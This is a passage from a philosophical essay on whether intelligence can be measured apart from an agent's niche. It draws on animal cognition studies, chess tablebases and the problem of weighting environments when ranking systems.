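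She also describes an animal that did very well in an artificial niche. In the 1970s, customers in amusement arcades could play tic-tac-toe against a chicken, which rarely lost. Judged by its results, the chicken was an excellent player in its booth, but it had only learned to peck a switch when a light flashed. A computer program then chose each square.

Barack and Jaegle (2022) argue in *Extended Intelligence* that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, rather than to the agent alone, because an agent's success usually depends on both. The chicken and the booth together certainly play well, but people who ask whether a chicken is intelligent want to know what the chicken contributes. To find out, we would have to take it out of the booth or replace the program with one that picks squares at random.

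Changing a system's surroundings is often the only way to find out what its success depends on, which counts against the complaint that a lookup table looks stupid only when we imagine it elsewhere. Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, makes this point about animals. An animal may forage efficiently and learn from experience in its natural home, but we can't tell from this whether it has a general ability to solve problems or one that works only for foraging. To find out, we have to give it arbitrary problems that it never meets in its niche.

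### Which changes of niche are fair?

However, every system fails if we move it far enough from its usual environment. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that people can achieve their goals in only a very limited range of environments. In interstellar space, the deep sea, the Earth's crust or the centre of a star, nearly all our plans would quickly fail. We also can't detect electric fields in water or dodge softballs while hovering. They write that putting a language model's server in a desert without power and then calling the model incompetent would be like a dolphin blaming us for our poor skills in its environment.

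We can allow for this by changing the problem while leaving the system everything it needs to operate. A chess player at the bottom of the sea fails for lack of air, so we learn nothing about her chess. When an eighth piece appears on the board, a seven-piece endgame tablebase still has its power, memory and processor but has no answer, and that failure is evidence of how it plays.

With animals, it is harder to know whether we have left them everything they need. Macphail describes an experiment in which rats that had been running for 256 food pellets suddenly got only 16. They slowed down and ran more slowly than rats that had always received 16. Goldfish did not slow down when their reward fell from 40 worms to 4, and the psychologist M. E. Bitterman concluded that fish, unlike rats, form no expectations. But rats also fail to show the effect in some conditions, such as when they run for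 a sugar solution instead of pellets. Bitterman's later work showed that goldfish could learn to associate two stimuli, the ability he had thought they lacked.

Macphail reviewed many such comparisons and found no demonstrated difference in intellect among vertebrates other than humans. He proposed that researchers assume there is none until somebody shows otherwise. This is a sensible starting point for research, but it is weak evidence that fish and chimpanzees are equally intelligent, because the same problems that make false differences easy to report could also hide real ones. It also rests on evidence from before 1987.

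His defence of comparison itself is stronger. Animals in different niches may share some mechanisms for solving problems, and whether they do is a question of fact. He suggests one such mechanism, the ability to learn which events go together, which would be useful everywhere because every niche contains causes and effects. If he is right, we can compare a fish and a rat on this ability without treating either animal's niche as the standard. But we would be comparing only one kind of learning, and we still wouldn't know how to weigh it against abilities that matter in only some niches, such as the ant's navigation.

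### Counting the situations in a niche

A defender who wants to rank whole systems could grade niches by their variety. A thermostat would then be intelligent only in a trivial sense, because its niche has only two kinds of situation, and a person who copes with a city would rank far above it. This ranking seems right and doesn't depend on a preference for human tasks.

It is hard to decide what counts as a different situation. Brockmann placed the wasp's prey at 16 positions around the burrow, including the one where the wasp had left it. We could count these as 16 situations, or as one, since in nearly all of them the wasp has to fetch the prey. Counting every physical difference gives any niche, including the thermostat's, almost unlimited variety. To count by the action required instead, we need to know which actions are different enough to matter.

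Even with an agreed way of counting situations, a niche with more of them isn't always more demanding. The seven-piece chess tables cover 424 trillion positions, probably more than the number of situations a wasp has to tell apart in her life. But those positions all belong to one game, while a wasp has to hunt, dig, find her way and look after her young. To include this variety in the measure, we would have to decide how much four kinds of task are worth compared with trillions of variations on one.

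Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that every way of doing this is arbitrary, because any formula that combines goals and environments into one score has an alternative that is about equally plausible and gives very different results. The problem arises even with two tasks. In an example from Barack and Jaegle, one agent scores 1 on the first task and 0 on the second, while another scores 0.5 on both. With equal weights they tie, so the slightest change in the weights decides which of them ranks higher. Grading niches by variety therefore brings back the problem of how to weight environments, which also arose for Legg and Hutter's formula.

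But some comparisons don't need weights. Suppose one niche contains every situation in another, plus others. A system that does at least as well in all the shared situations and also copes with the extra ones is clearly the better decider. For example, a program that played perfectly with up to eight pieces would outrank a seven-piece table. A wasp and an ant can't be ranked this way, because neither niche contains the other.

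Within a single niche, there is also a natural way to weight decisions, by how often each situation occurs and how much harm a mistake does. Prey may rarely slip away from a wasp on flat ground, but it slipped away from wasp number 91, on her slope, six times in a row. Biologists can measure how often such things happen and how much time or how many offspring a wasp loses as a result. This gives them a reasonable basis for saying that one wasp decides better than another in the same place, but not for weighing a wasp's successful burrows against an ant's walk home.
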